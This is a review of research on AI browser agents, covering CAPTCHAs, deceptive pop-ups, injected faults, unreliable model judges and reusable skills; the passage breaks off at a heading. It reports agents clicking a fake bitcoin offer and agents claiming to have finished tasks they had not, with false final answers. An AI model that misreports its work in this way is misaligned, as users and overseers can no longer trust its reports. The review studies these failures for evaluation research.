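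The agents tested in *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) coped better with ordinary pop-ups, typically handling a harmless window with a close button correctly. They did very badly with a deceptive window that offered free bitcoin and had a large green button leading to an unrelated site. Over 112 tasks on copies of popular websites, GPT-4o clicked the button in 109, the open model GPT-OSS 20B in 110, and Qwen2.5-VL in 97. Some agents then carried on with the task on the wrong site. One that was supposed to be shopping typed "laptop" into the search box of a prank website. A script would not have responded to the offer, because it reads only the parts of a page that its programmer specified.

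### CAPTCHAs and other barriers

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to let people in and keep programs out, generally stop browser agents. In the user study, CAPTCHAs and similar checks came up in 15 of 218 annotated examples. Anupam and colleagues then wrote 220 tasks for Expedia, a travel site that reliably blocked their agents with a CAPTCHA. Agents get stuck partly because the pieces of the puzzle may not be clickable elements in the DOM, so the model has no reference to act on.

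Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHeal*, wrote rules of conduct for agents that meet a barrier and tested agents against them. Their 855 tasks involve nine families of barriers that retrying does not remove, including CAPTCHAs, paywalls, login pages and dead links. The rules forbid an agent to solve a human-verification check on the user's behalf or to disguise what it is. It may log in with details the user has supplied. If the same content is openly available from another legitimate source, the agent should use that source. If only the user can remove the barrier, the agent should stop, name the obstacle and ask for help.

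Average success fell from 89.4 percent without barriers to 43.7 percent with them. Agents rarely asked the user for help, even when nothing else could work, and spent many steps on pointless retries. They also accepted pages that resembled the one they needed but had different content. An agent that finds the right answer by breaking a rule gets no credit, so the score reflects conduct as well as ability. The agents' instructions did not include the rules, and adding them might prevent some of the failures. In the chair shop, following the rules would mean handing the browser to the user when the CAPTCHA appears and continuing once the user has solved it. Ordering a similar chair from another shop would not fulfil the request.

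### Going straight to an address

Users in *BrowserArena* also complained about agents that went directly to a website and then got lost there. Anupam and colleagues didn't reproduce the problem in a follow-up test, which gave each of the five models 100 trivia questions. In only one of the 500 runs did an agent go directly to a Wikipedia page, and in nearly all the others it searched Google, answered from memory or failed. Trivia questions are probably a poor test because they don't name a website. Aghzal and colleagues found better evidence on real sites, where agents invented addresses. Redesigns can add to such errors, because they often move pages to new addresses and a model's memory of a site dates from its training.

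### Network faults and slow scripts

Some interruptions come from the connection or the server. Kara and colleagues simulated them with a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent and the website and can alter them. This let them add faults to three existing benchmarks without modifying the agents or the sites. They ran agents using GPT-4o on 660 WebArena tasks, the 112 tasks of REAL (the copies of popular websites from the bitcoin test) and 643 WebVoyager tasks on live sites.

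In the network fault, the page was delayed by ten seconds and an error page appeared in its place. In the server fault, the site returned error code 500, which signals an internal problem. A person would probably reload the page in both cases. In some runs, the prompt therefore advised the agent to refresh after a temporary error. The success rates are in percent:

| | No fault | Network fault | With advice | Server fault | With advice |
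|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager | 42.0 | 2.0 | 41.0 | 30.0 | 41.0 |

On WebArena, the average run fell from 12.6 steps to about 3 because the agent declared the task impossible and stopped. WebVoyager's agent is instructed to go to Google when it meets an error. This helped after server faults but not after network faults. Kara and colleagues suggest that the model inferred that Google would be unreachable too, and gave up. But the agent's runs grew from 17 to 24 steps, which looks more like repeated failed attempts than giving up.

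The advice worked almost completely on WebVoyager, partly on WebArena, and hardly at all on REAL. The paper's text and table disagree about WebVoyager's gain after server faults, which the text puts at only a quarter of a point. If the table is right, much of the damage happened because the agents lacked a single instruction. An agent program could even reload a page after an error 500 without calling the model, like a retry in a script. Reloading is safe when the agent is only reading a page, but it can be risky after an order because the shop may have accepted the first request before the error appeared.

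A third fault delayed the site's scripts, which left buttons or images missing or broken. The two agents that use Playwright did noticeably worse once the delay exceeded 5 seconds, while WebVoyager's agent, which uses Selenium, did so only at 30 seconds. Selenium waits for a page to load fully by default, which may have helped. But the agents, websites and page representations also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the driver. Live sites also load many more scripts than the copies do, so delaying a few of them does less damage.

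### Changes that newer models miss

GPT-4o is old by now. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, ran a similar experiment on models released up to April 2026. Their benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 tasks on seven self-hosted sites modelled on services such as Gmail and Amazon. Each agent attempted every task twice, once on the normal site and once after a change that a competent user could work around. A program then inspected the site's stored data, so a run passed only if the agent had made every required change and damaged nothing else. These are some of the pass rates, in percent:

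| | Normal site | Changed site |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3 | 35.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5 | 31.6 |
| People, first attempt | 76.4 | 66.4 |
| People, second attempt | 80.7 | 75.0 |

The people did a subset of 140 tasks. Across six models that read the page as text, the pass rate dropped by 17.9 to 27.6 points. Yin and colleagues also report that the agents failed, on average, 49 percent of the tasks they had solved on the normal site. The 49 percent figure exaggerates the effect of the changes, because agents vary from run to run and would have failed some of those tasks on a second run of the unchanged site. The difference in pass rates doesn't have this problem, since lucky and unlucky runs occur on both versions of the site.

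The most damaging of the common changes was a false success message. When an agent tried to save something, the site returned an ordinary success code or showed a "Saved" notice but left the stored data unchanged. After discarding a set number of attempts, the site saved normally, so an agent that checked the result and tried again could still succeed. Agents failed 70 percent of these runs. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a false confirmation and finished at the fifth step without opening the order page.

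In 75 percent of the failures that Yin and colleagues classified for the six models, the agent declared itself finished while a required change was missing. Agents that saw only screenshots more often got stuck repeating an action. Slow responses were less of a problem for most of the text-reading models. On about 25 tasks where waiting was the main difficulty, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score did not drop and GPT-5.4's fell by 4 percentage points (one task), but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 24.

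BreakingWeb provides little evidence about redesigns, because fewer than one in twenty of its changes affect how the browser draws the page. Most of the changes add misleading records, such as near-identical products, or interfere with the server's replies.

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing redesigns on more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It has 65 tasks, set on six Russian-language test sites, and 87 variants of them, nearly all of which change a single control or the colour theme. In one variant of a train booking, the agent types the date into a field instead of picking it from a calendar. The request and the conditions for success stay the same. This design is right for measuring how much a new control hurts an agent's performance, but the published scores combine originals and variants.

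The combined scores do limit how large the loss can be. The best agent, which ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed 125 of the 152 tasks. Even if it completed all 65 originals, it must also have completed 60 of the 87 variants, or 69 percent. The variants could therefore have lowered this agent's success rate by at most 31 points, and the true loss may be far smaller.

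## How success is judged and what agents score

A success rate such as 125 out of 152 depends on the judge as well as the agent, and the judge can err by accepting a failed run or rejecting a successful one.

### Scripts, people and models as judges

A script checks the state in which the agent left the site. WorkArena's scripts inspect the internal state of ServiceNow, according to *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), so an agent can't pass by claiming to have ordered a laptop. This check requires access to a site's stored data, which researchers have on test sites but rarely on live ones. The task must also have a checkable end state. REAL, the set of copied websites, compares the stored data before and after any task that changes something, but uses a model to grade answers to requests for information.

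People can judge almost any task, but they are slow. For *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), Xue, Qi and colleagues had at least two people label every run of six agents on 300 tasks, and a third person settled disagreements.

A model judge reads the trace, which is the record of the agent's actions, usually with a screenshot of each step. The judge that came with the WebVoyager benchmark receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but no list of actions. Xue and colleagues built a successor, WebJudge, which works in three steps:

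1. A model lists the key points of the task. For the chair order, these would be a price under 200 euros, sorting by rating, and the top chair in the basket.
2. The model describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. It decides between success and failure from the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because such answers often describe things that never happened.

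### The wrong chair in the basket

Suppose the agent has set the price limit and chosen "Rating" in the sorting menu. It takes its next snapshot before the shop has re-sorted the list, so the Turin chair, with 4.2 stars, is still at the top. The agent clicks that chair's button, sees one item in the basket and reports that it has added the top-rated chair. By then the page shows the Bergen chair first, with 4.8 stars.

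A benchmark's author might check the result with either of these conditions:

```python
# Accepts the Turin chair
len(basket) == 1 and basket[0].price < 200

# Accepts only the Bergen chair
[item.name for item in basket] == ["Bergen chair"]
```

The run meets the price condition but not the name condition. On a live shop, however, the name condition would also fail correct runs once another chair overtook the Bergen. A model that reads only the agent's report and the last screenshot would probably accept the run, because the basket does hold one chair at 179 euros. To catch the mistake, a judge has to compare the basket with the screenshot of the re-sorted list.

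### Failed runs that model judges accept

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, measured how often model judges make each kind of error. Their team, from Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, used runs by Fara-7B, a small computer-use model. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled 106 more on Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark of 300 live tasks from *An Illusion of Progress?*. The error rates are in percent:

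| Judge (model) | In-house: failures accepted | In-house: successes rejected | Online-Mind2Web: failures accepted | Online-Mind2Web: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's (GPT-4o) | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager's (GPT-5.2) | 10 | 44 | 28 | 18 |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 57 | 26 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 1 | 32 | 8 | 31 |

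The paper's headline figures are from the in-house runs, where the two earlier judges accepted 45 and 22 percent of failures as successes. Both judges accepted a larger share on Online-Mind2Web.

Such errors can change a score completely. If an agent truly completes a share $p$ of its tasks, and the judge accepts a share $\alpha$ of failures and rejects a share $\beta$ of successes, the reported success rate is

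$$R = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha$$

The published accuracy figures imply that people credited Fara-7B with completing about a sixth of the 106 tasks. WebVoyager's original judge passes 88 percent of successful runs and 60 percent of failed ones, so it would score Fara-7B at $\tfrac{1}{6}(0.88) + \tfrac{5}{6}(0.60) \approx 65$ percent. WebJudge would score it at about 48 percent. Those 106 runs may have been unusually hard to judge, since WebJudge's score was only 32.2 percent on a larger set of 298 Fara-7B runs. The score from the Universal Verifier, the team's own judge, was 15.8 percent on that larger set.

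The Universal Verifier writes its criteria from the task before it sees the run, so that it can't fit them to what the agent did. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the basket. It scores the agent's conduct separately from whether the task was completed, so an agent can get full marks for conduct and still fail the task if a shop requires a login that the agent doesn't have.

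The Universal Verifier's false acceptance rate of 1 percent is too favorable, because the first author had refined the judge on those same 140 runs through 32 experiments. The 8 percent rate on outside runs is a fairer measure. The Universal Verifier also rejected about a third of the runs that people called successful, so it would understate a good agent's score. Giving the older judges a newer model mostly reduced their false acceptances and increased their false rejections.

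Human labels are also imperfect. The outside annotators agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6 percent of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They had probably overlooked some failures, although a confident explanation could also have swayed them.

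Checking results with programs involves the same tradeoff between accepting failures and rejecting successes. In *AgentProofBench* (2026), model-generated programs accepted 3.5 percent of failed outcomes, while a model judging directly accepted 31.7 percent. But the programs also accepted only 77.8 percent of valid outcomes, compared with 98.6 percent for the model. *VeriCUA* (2026) lets the judge decline to answer. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this judge accepted 13.9 percent of failures, compared with 27.9 percent for an ordinary model judge, but it reached a verdict on only 78 percent of the runs.

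### Successful runs that scripts reject

Scoring scripts tend to be too strict. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 public runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. Two models labelled every run, and two groups of people then labelled 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | Actually successful | Broken task | Unclear |
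|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3 percent) were wrong. Excluding the desktop tasks, 13 of 93 (14 percent) were wrong. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum but was still marked as failing. In an AssistantBench run, the search engine returned an error and Google then showed a CAPTCHA, so the agent had no fair chance to complete the task. WorkArena's checks of stored records had no detected errors. Because the samples are small, the true share of wrong verdicts for WebArena could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 42 percent.

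The effect on a good agent's score is modest. An agent that scores 60 percent would gain about four points if 10.7 percent of its failures, the average in this audit, turned out to be successes. Dong and colleagues did not check any runs that had passed, so the audit could not find runs wrongly marked as successes. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) also re-examined only failures, so its corrections could raise scores but never lower them. It reports the original scores alongside the corrected ones.

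*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced crude text matching with comparisons that treat "Jan" and "January" as equal. These changes cut false rejections by about 11 percent on the one agent tested. Agents must now return a structured reply stating whether they retrieved information, changed something or only navigated. The benchmark compares this reply with the expected one. For tasks that involve reaching a page or changing something, it also checks a log of the browser's network requests for evidence that the agent did so.

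The new checks also fail some runs that the original checks wrongly passed. In an example from ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, an agent opens the right page but never retrieves the data the task required. The original checker passed the run because it checked only which page the agent reached. *Environment Maps* (2026) reports similar cases, in which checkers written in the original style passed runs with invented answers.

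However, checking network requests can also misjudge success. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, an agent that can create a forum post through the site's API instead of the page. The post exists, but the browser never sends the request that the checker looks for. A checker that relied on requests alone could also accept the false confirmations in BreakingWeb, where the server reports success but stores nothing.

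Repairs to WebArena make its scores harder to compare. *Surfer 2* (2025) made its own corrections to 71 task labels and replaced the benchmark's scoring method. The "Hard" subset of WebArena Verified has 137 tasks according to its paper's abstract and 258 according to its documentation, so a score on it means little unless the version is given.

### Online-Mind2Web, from 61 to 97 percent

Xue and colleagues created Online-Mind2Web because they distrusted scores of around 90 percent on WebVoyager, which covers only 15 websites. A simple agent that typed a query into Google and opened a result, without using the website any further, solved 51 of 100 tasks sampled from the benchmark. WebVoyager scores also depend heavily on how a team runs the test. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) standardised the procedure in *Emergence WebVoyager* and measured a score of 68.6 percent for OpenAI's Operator,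 compared with the 87 percent OpenAI had reported.

For the new benchmark, the researchers checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web and found that 47 percent were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. They kept or rewrote some of the others, borrowed more tasks and wrote new ones, and left out sites with strong protection against bots. The benchmark has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. A person needs at most 5 steps for each of the 83 easy tasks and at least 11 for each of the 74 hard ones. The simple search agent solved only 22 of 100 sampled tasks.

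In the original experiment, people judged Operator successful on 61.3 percent of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3 percent. The other four agents, including Browser Use, scored between 28 and 31 percent. Wrong or missing filters and sorting made up 57.7 percent of Operator's errors, so a failure on the chair order would have been typical.

Scores have since risen steeply, but with different judges:

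| Agent | Score | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (2025) | 61.3% | People |
| The same Operator runs | 58.3% | WebJudge with o4-mini |
| The same Operator runs | 71.8% | WebJudge with GPT-4o |
| GPT-5 with marked screenshots | 62.0% | WebJudge |
| The same GPT-5 runs | 48.6% | Universal Verifier |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | Not published by OpenAI |
| Browser Use Cloud (March 2026) | 97% | Browser Use's own agent |

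Changing only the judge moved Operator's score by 13.5 points and GPT-5's by 13.4. A judge's reliability also varies with the runs it scores. Xue and colleagues found that WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7 percent of verdicts, but Rosset and colleagues, using WebJudge with the same underlying model, measured 64 percent agreement on Fara-7B's runs.

The 97 percent figure comes from Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*. Müller, a co-founder of Browser Use, had the coding agent Claude Code revise the company's browser agent in a loop, testing each version and keeping the best. The most useful revision let the agent write Python to extract data from a page. A judge given only screenshots would treat such data as invented, so the company built a judge that is itself an agent.

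That is a good reason to change the judge, but the loop then used the new judge to decide which versions to keep. Ordinary judging errors could hardly have produced the score. If the agent actually completed 70 percent of the tasks, the judge would have had to accept 90 percent of its failures to report 97 percent. That might happen if the loop had kept versions whose mistakes the judge systematically overlooks. Müller says that the company aligned the judge with human verdicts, but doesn't say how closely they agree. The company did keep some data out of the loop, count all 300 tasks and publish its results and judgments, so others can judge the same runs again.

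Agents have improved since 2025, but the 36-point gap between Operator and Browser Use also reflects a different judge and possibly different tasks, because the benchmark's maintainers replace tasks that stop working. Costs can vary widely even for the same score. On Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 29 percent for $8.83, and o3 reached the same score for $371.59.

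### Tasks that end in a finished product

Agents score much lower when they have to deliver something that a person could use. *EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents EverydayBench, a set of 77 requests with no single right answer, such as finding a bag under $75 for a full day of backpacking. Each task has an average of 7.6 conditions for success, all fixed in advance, but the agent chooses which bag to recommend. Programs check details such as arithmetic and file format, and a model compares each factual claim with the current version of the page the agent cites. Another judging step then scores each part of the result from 1 to 5. To pass, the agent needs at least 85 percent overall and no part below 3.

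Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first among 23 configurations, each passing 42 of 77 tasks (54.55 percent). GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each passed 38. The gap could be due to chance, because a score near 50 percent on 77 tasks has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. All configurations together passed 32.3 percent of their runs. The agents worked in programs such as Claude Code and Codex, which can fetch pages without operating a browser, so the scores reflect research and writing more than browser operation.

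Many requests have conditions that the user doesn't mention. One user wanted a quick market check before buying a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out for short stays. GPT-6 Sol's answer mentioned that the property had to be legally eligible, but the agent didn't check whether local rules allowed such rentals. Other answers made claims that their sources didn't support. GPT-5.6 Luna placed a 2027 conference in Nashville but cited a page that listed it in Seattle. The strongest agents usually lost only one point out of five for a fault. Their most common fault was adding details that the cited page didn't support.

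A correct answer can also go out of date. When Huang and colleagues rescored the same finished work 30 days later, its average score had fallen from 69 to 61 percent because prices and other details on the cited pages had changed.

Gill and colleagues' benchmark of document, spreadsheet and slide tasks, published in September 2026, is harder still. Its tasks take people more than two hours on average. The best system, Perplexity's Comet browser running Claude Opus 4.7, fully completed three of the 110 tasks, all three of them documents, although it passed 64.7 percent of the individual checks. It did best on checks for exact values, passing 83 percent, compared with 65 percent of layout checks. One of its slide decks passed 59 percent of its checks but was too visually messy to present.

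The scoring rule partly explains the near-zero result. A task has about 25 checks and the agent must pass them all, so an agent with an independent 90 percent chance of passing each one would complete only about 7 percent of tasks. Errors by the checking programs also compound. The programs agreed with an expert on 82 of 100 sampled checks. If they wrongly failed just 5 percent of correct items, a perfect result would pass all 25 checks only 28 percent of the time. The 18 disagreements are not broken down into wrong passes and wrong failures, and each program did accept a reference solution made by a person. Still, the low share of checks passed shows that most of the failures are real.

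Agents also have difficulty with tasks that span several websites. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines shopping, maps, videos and other services into 420 tasks that involve three websites on average. A typical task requires seven complex operations, such as dragging a map or setting a slider, and four visual interpretations, such as reading a trend from a chart. The best of eight browser agents completed 8.0 percent of the tasks.

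### Once in k runs, or every time

Most of these scores come from one run per task, which doesn't tell a user whether the agent would succeed again tomorrow. Researchers use two measures for repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If every run succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

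Suppose the agent gets the chair order right 80 percent of the time. Over five runs, it succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.2^5 \approx 0.9997$, but succeeds every time with probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. Even at 95 percent per run, it succeeds all five times only 77 percent of the time.

The average score doesn't determine either measure, because an agent's chance of success can vary from task to task. Take two agents that both average 80 percent over ten tasks. One has an 80 percent chance on every task, so its average pass^5 is 33 percent. The other always completes eight tasks and never completes the other two, so its average pass^5 is 80 percent. A user could rely on the second agent for those eight tasks, while the first might fail at any of them.

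A team has to run each task several times to estimate these measures. If 8 of 10 runs succeed, there are 120 ways to choose three runs, and 56 of those choices contain only successes. The estimate for pass^3 is therefore $56/120 \approx 0.47$. Every choice of three contains at least one success, so the estimate for pass@3 is 1.

Pass@k is useful when failed attempts do no harm and a reliable judge can pick out the good one, as when an agent looks up a price several times. It is of little use for tasks such as placing an order, where an agent that succeeds on its third attempt may already have bought two wrong items. If the judge wrongly accepts the first purchase, the agent will stop there. Han's count of solved WebFovea tasks used each task's best run, so it is also closer to pass@k than to a normal success rate.

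### Scores of the newest models

Browser scores tend to be published after the models are released, and the closest figures for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are their predecessors' scores. According to Anthropic's release page, as cited by Tabbit (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 completed 82 percent of Browserbase's hardest browser-agent benchmark, at about ten minutes per task. Claude Opus 5 completed 74 percent and Fable 5 completed 57 percent.

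Scores also depend on the benchmark. Raman's *Claude Fable 5 Is the New SOTA Browser Agent* gives Fable 5 a score of 80 percent on a different test, the open-source Browser Agent Benchmark, where GPT-5.5 scored 12 points lower. That is 23 points more than Fable 5 managed on Browserbase's test.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. OSWorld 2.0 covers computer use in general, so its scores are only a rough guide to browser work. Google's nearest figure is 82 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash on WebPageBench.

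The highest score Steel.dev lists for the original WebArena is 74.3 percent, from February 2026, about four points below what people scored in 2023. Agents have more room to improve on the newer WebArena-Pro.

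## Saved procedures and site tools in place of clicking

After an agent puts the right chair in the basket, it usually starts the next order from scratch. The model has to find the price field, the sorting menu and the button again, and it can make a mistake at each one. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) argues that clicks are too small a unit for this work, because people think of a task in larger steps, such as searching for flights that meet certain criteria.

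An agent can take actions larger than a single click by replaying a procedure it learned in earlier runs, calling a tool that wraps one of the site's own functions, such as search, or using an interface that the site's owner provides for programs. The first two usually still operate the page, so a redesign can break them. An interface from the owner can survive a redesign, but the agent depends on the owner to build one.

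### The chair search as a saved function

Papers usually call a learned procedure a skill. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, describe a system that handles skills from start to finish:

1. Recording. The agent attempts a pool of tasks, and the system keeps the runs that succeeded.
2. Generalising. A language model compares at least two successful runs of similar tasks. Whatever differs between them, such as the price limit, becomes a parameter.
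3. Storing. The new skill has to work on another task of the same kind before it enters the library. The library holds its steps, a description, a condition that must be true before it runs and one that must be true afterwards.
4. Replaying. The model picks a skill and fills in the parameters, and the agent program carries out the steps.
5. Maintaining. The system merges duplicates, deletes unused skills and suspends any skill whose recent success rate falls below 60 percent.

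The second step needs two runs because a single order for a chair under 200 euros doesn't show whether 200 belongs to the procedure or to that one customer. From two orders with different limits and sort orders, the model might write:

```python
def find_chairs(page, max_price, sort_by):
    # Before: the page lists office chairs
    page.get_by_label("Maximum price (€)").fill(str(max_price))
    page.get_by_label("Sort by").select_option(sort_by)
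    # After: no listed price is above max_price,
    #        and the chairs are in the order of sort_by
```

For the usual task, the model now calls `find_chairs(page, 200, "Rating")` and then chooses the chair and the colour as before. Skills can also call other skills, so a later `order_chair` could begin by calling `find_chairs`.

The function finds its fields by label because stored element references would soon expire. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes how skills that store these references can fail silently, raise an error or act on the wrong element after their first action changes the page.

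### What a redesign does to the function

The function finds the price field by its label, so it still works if the field's id changes. If the shop changes the label to "Price up to", the function times out, and finding the field again fixes it. If the shop adds an "Apply" button, every line runs without an error, but the list stays unfiltered. Only the condition at the end can detect this failure, and a new selector won't fix it because the procedure is missing a step.

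Recorded website tests have the same weakness. According to *SkillShift-Bench*, earlier research found that such tests break mostly because selectors stop matching or the page structure changes, and less often because a feature has disappeared. Many repairs therefore only have to find an element again. *DRIVE* (2026) patches the selectors of a failing skill and deletes the skill if it keeps failing. *Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026) repairs selectors by searching the page with fixed rules instead of a model. In a single demonstration, its program replaced a selector deliberately written to match nothing with a working one in under a second.

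The "Apply" button needs an approach more like *ReUseIt* (2025), which runs a task several times and uses the failures to create checks that run before and after each action. When a check fails, the agent can try alternative actions taken from successful runs. *ContractSkill* (2026) saves its repairs in the stored skill, so later runs and other models can use the corrected version.

*SkillShift-Bench* tested learned skills on 355 tasks in GitLab, Magento and WordPress, using other versions or themes of each site, altered page code, and pop-ups that block the controls. Success rates fell and skills failed more often, with pop-ups having the worst effect. Editing a stored procedure doesn't help much against pop-ups because they can appear at any step. The agent has to close the window and then resume the procedure where it stopped.

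### SCAFFOLD with delays and shuffled attributes

He and colleagues built their agent, SCAFFOLD, on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. It completed 42.7 percent of WebArena's tasks, compared with 31.6 percent for SkillRL and 29.1 percent for SkillWeaver, two other systems that learn skills. Much of that lead comes from also training the model on its own successful runs after each round. With the skill library alone, the agent completed 34.7 percent.

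Reuse also cut each successful task to 79,000 tokens and 61 seconds, compared with 224,000 tokens and 102 seconds for an ordinary step-by-step agent.

He and colleagues then repeated the WebArena test under three disturbances. The success rates are in percent:

| | Undisturbed | Delay of up to 3 seconds before each action | Shuffled ids, classes and similar attributes | Seven days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
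| SkillWeaver | 29.1 | 25.3 | 24.7 | 26.5 |
| SkillRL | 31.6 | 28.0 | 27.6 | 28.9 |
| SCAFFOLD | 42.7 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.4 |

SCAFFOLD lost at most 2.1 points. The other two lost between 3.6 and 4.4 points from delays and shuffled attributes, and just under 3 points after the seven-day gap. He et al. credit SCAFFOLD's smaller losses to two design choices. Its skills describe their targets in words, such as "the search input", and a small vision model matches the description to the current page. Each skill also checks its result and retries once if the result is wrong.

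That explanation fits the shuffled-attribute result well, since a description doesn't depend on an id. The seven-day test is much weaker evidence, because WebArena's self-hosted sites are unlikely to change in a week and SCAFFOLD's drop of 1.3 points is close to the normal variation between runs. None of the disturbances moves a field or adds an "Apply" button, so the table can't show how well the skills would work in a new workflow.

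### WALT and tools made from a site's functions

*WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) turns functions that a site already offers, such as searching, sorting or posting a comment, into tools an agent can call. A browser agent demonstrates each function, a second agent writes a tool with defined inputs, and a test run checks it. If the test fails, the second agent revises the tool.

WALT also looks for shortcuts through web addresses. If filtering the chairs leads to `chairs.example/office?max=200&sort=rating`, the tool can open that address directly without using the price field. The tool then keeps working after a redesign that preserves the address format. If a tool fails, a fresh agent tries to do the same task by ordinary browsing.

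WALT completed 50.1 percent of the tasks in WebArena and 52.9 percent in VisualWebArena, a related benchmark that requires looking at images. The best earlier system in the comparison scored 50.2 percent on VisualWebArena. On VisualWebArena's classified-ads site, the discovered tools alone raised GPT-5 mini's success rate from 57.5 to 61.5 percent and cut the average run from 8.9 to 6.5 steps. Adding a better page reader and a separate check of the result brought the full system to 64.1 percent. Tools that the researchers demonstrated by hand reached 66.0 percent without either addition.

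Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, retested WALT and SkillWeaver with five models. They also tested an agent that could call programming interfaces written by people for WebArena's sites. These are the WebArena success rates for four of the models, in percent, without and then with the tools:

| Model | WALT | SkillWeaver | Interfaces written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.9 → 50.9 | 39.2 → 37.4 | 36.5 → 49.9 |
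| GPT-5 mini | 46.2 → 46.0 | 26.0 → 27.3 | 19.3 → 38.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4 → 28.6 | 11.0 → 13.1 | 10.1 → 22.5 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 35.3 → 40.2 | 23.6 → 22.9 | 16.6 → 31.2 |

GPT-5 mini wrote WALT's tools, which helped weaker models but slightly hurt GPT-5's performance. Lou and colleagues conclude that generated tools mainly transfer ability from a stronger model to a weaker one. GPT-5's losses were only about two points, so the safer conclusion is that the tools didn't help it. Prabhu and colleagues reported that stronger models gained more, but their comparison included no model stronger than GPT-5 mini.

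The human-written interfaces raised every model's score by 12.4 to 19.6 points. Part of this gain made up for a weak browsing agent, which read pages without screenshots. When Lou and colleagues added screenshots, GPT-5's gain from the interfaces fell from 10.9 to 6.0 points on the shop administration site and from 18.8 to 16.0 on the forum. Even with the interfaces, GPT-5 scored 49.9 percent, three points less than WALT's agent without tools.

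A larger set of tools can cover more tasks, but it also gives the agent more to search through. WALT had about 8 tools per site, and its agent called none of them in 45 percent of tasks. The hand-written interfaces offered 437 functions per site, and the agent called none of them in only 11 percent of tasks, but it needed extra steps and many more tokens to find the right function. SkillWeaver averaged 88 tools per site, many of them so specific that the agent never used them. Enabling tools generally raised token use in all three systems, and only WALT's agent took fewer steps.

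A strong model may do better with a written procedure it can adapt. When Lou and colleagues rewrote SkillWeaver's functions as plain-language instructions, GPT-5 did better with them than with the functions or with no help, but GPT-5 nano did not benefit in the same way. In the chair shop, a model given the instruction "set the maximum price, then sort" can also click "Apply" if the page shows that button.

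### Shops with an interface for programs

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, measured what an agent gains when shops provide tools for it. They built four test shops and gave four models 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a product or completing a purchase. One agent browsed the shops' pages through the accessibility tree. Another used MCP to call search, basket and checkout functions on each shop's server.

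| Average over four models | Browsing | Shop's functions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully completed | 57% | 62% |
| Tokens per task | 241,000 | 140,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.52 | $0.27 |
| Time per task | 291 seconds | 62 seconds |

The savings are clearer than the gain in success. The functions raised accuracy on basket and checkout tasks from 0.77 to 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 1. They didn't help with vague requests, such as a keyboard suited to remote work, where the model has to decide what the customer would like. Browsing scored 0.63 on those and the functions scored 0.59. Some of the difference between the two agents may also come from better search results, because the shops' functions searched by meaning while the browsing agent had only the ordinary search box.

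### WebMCP

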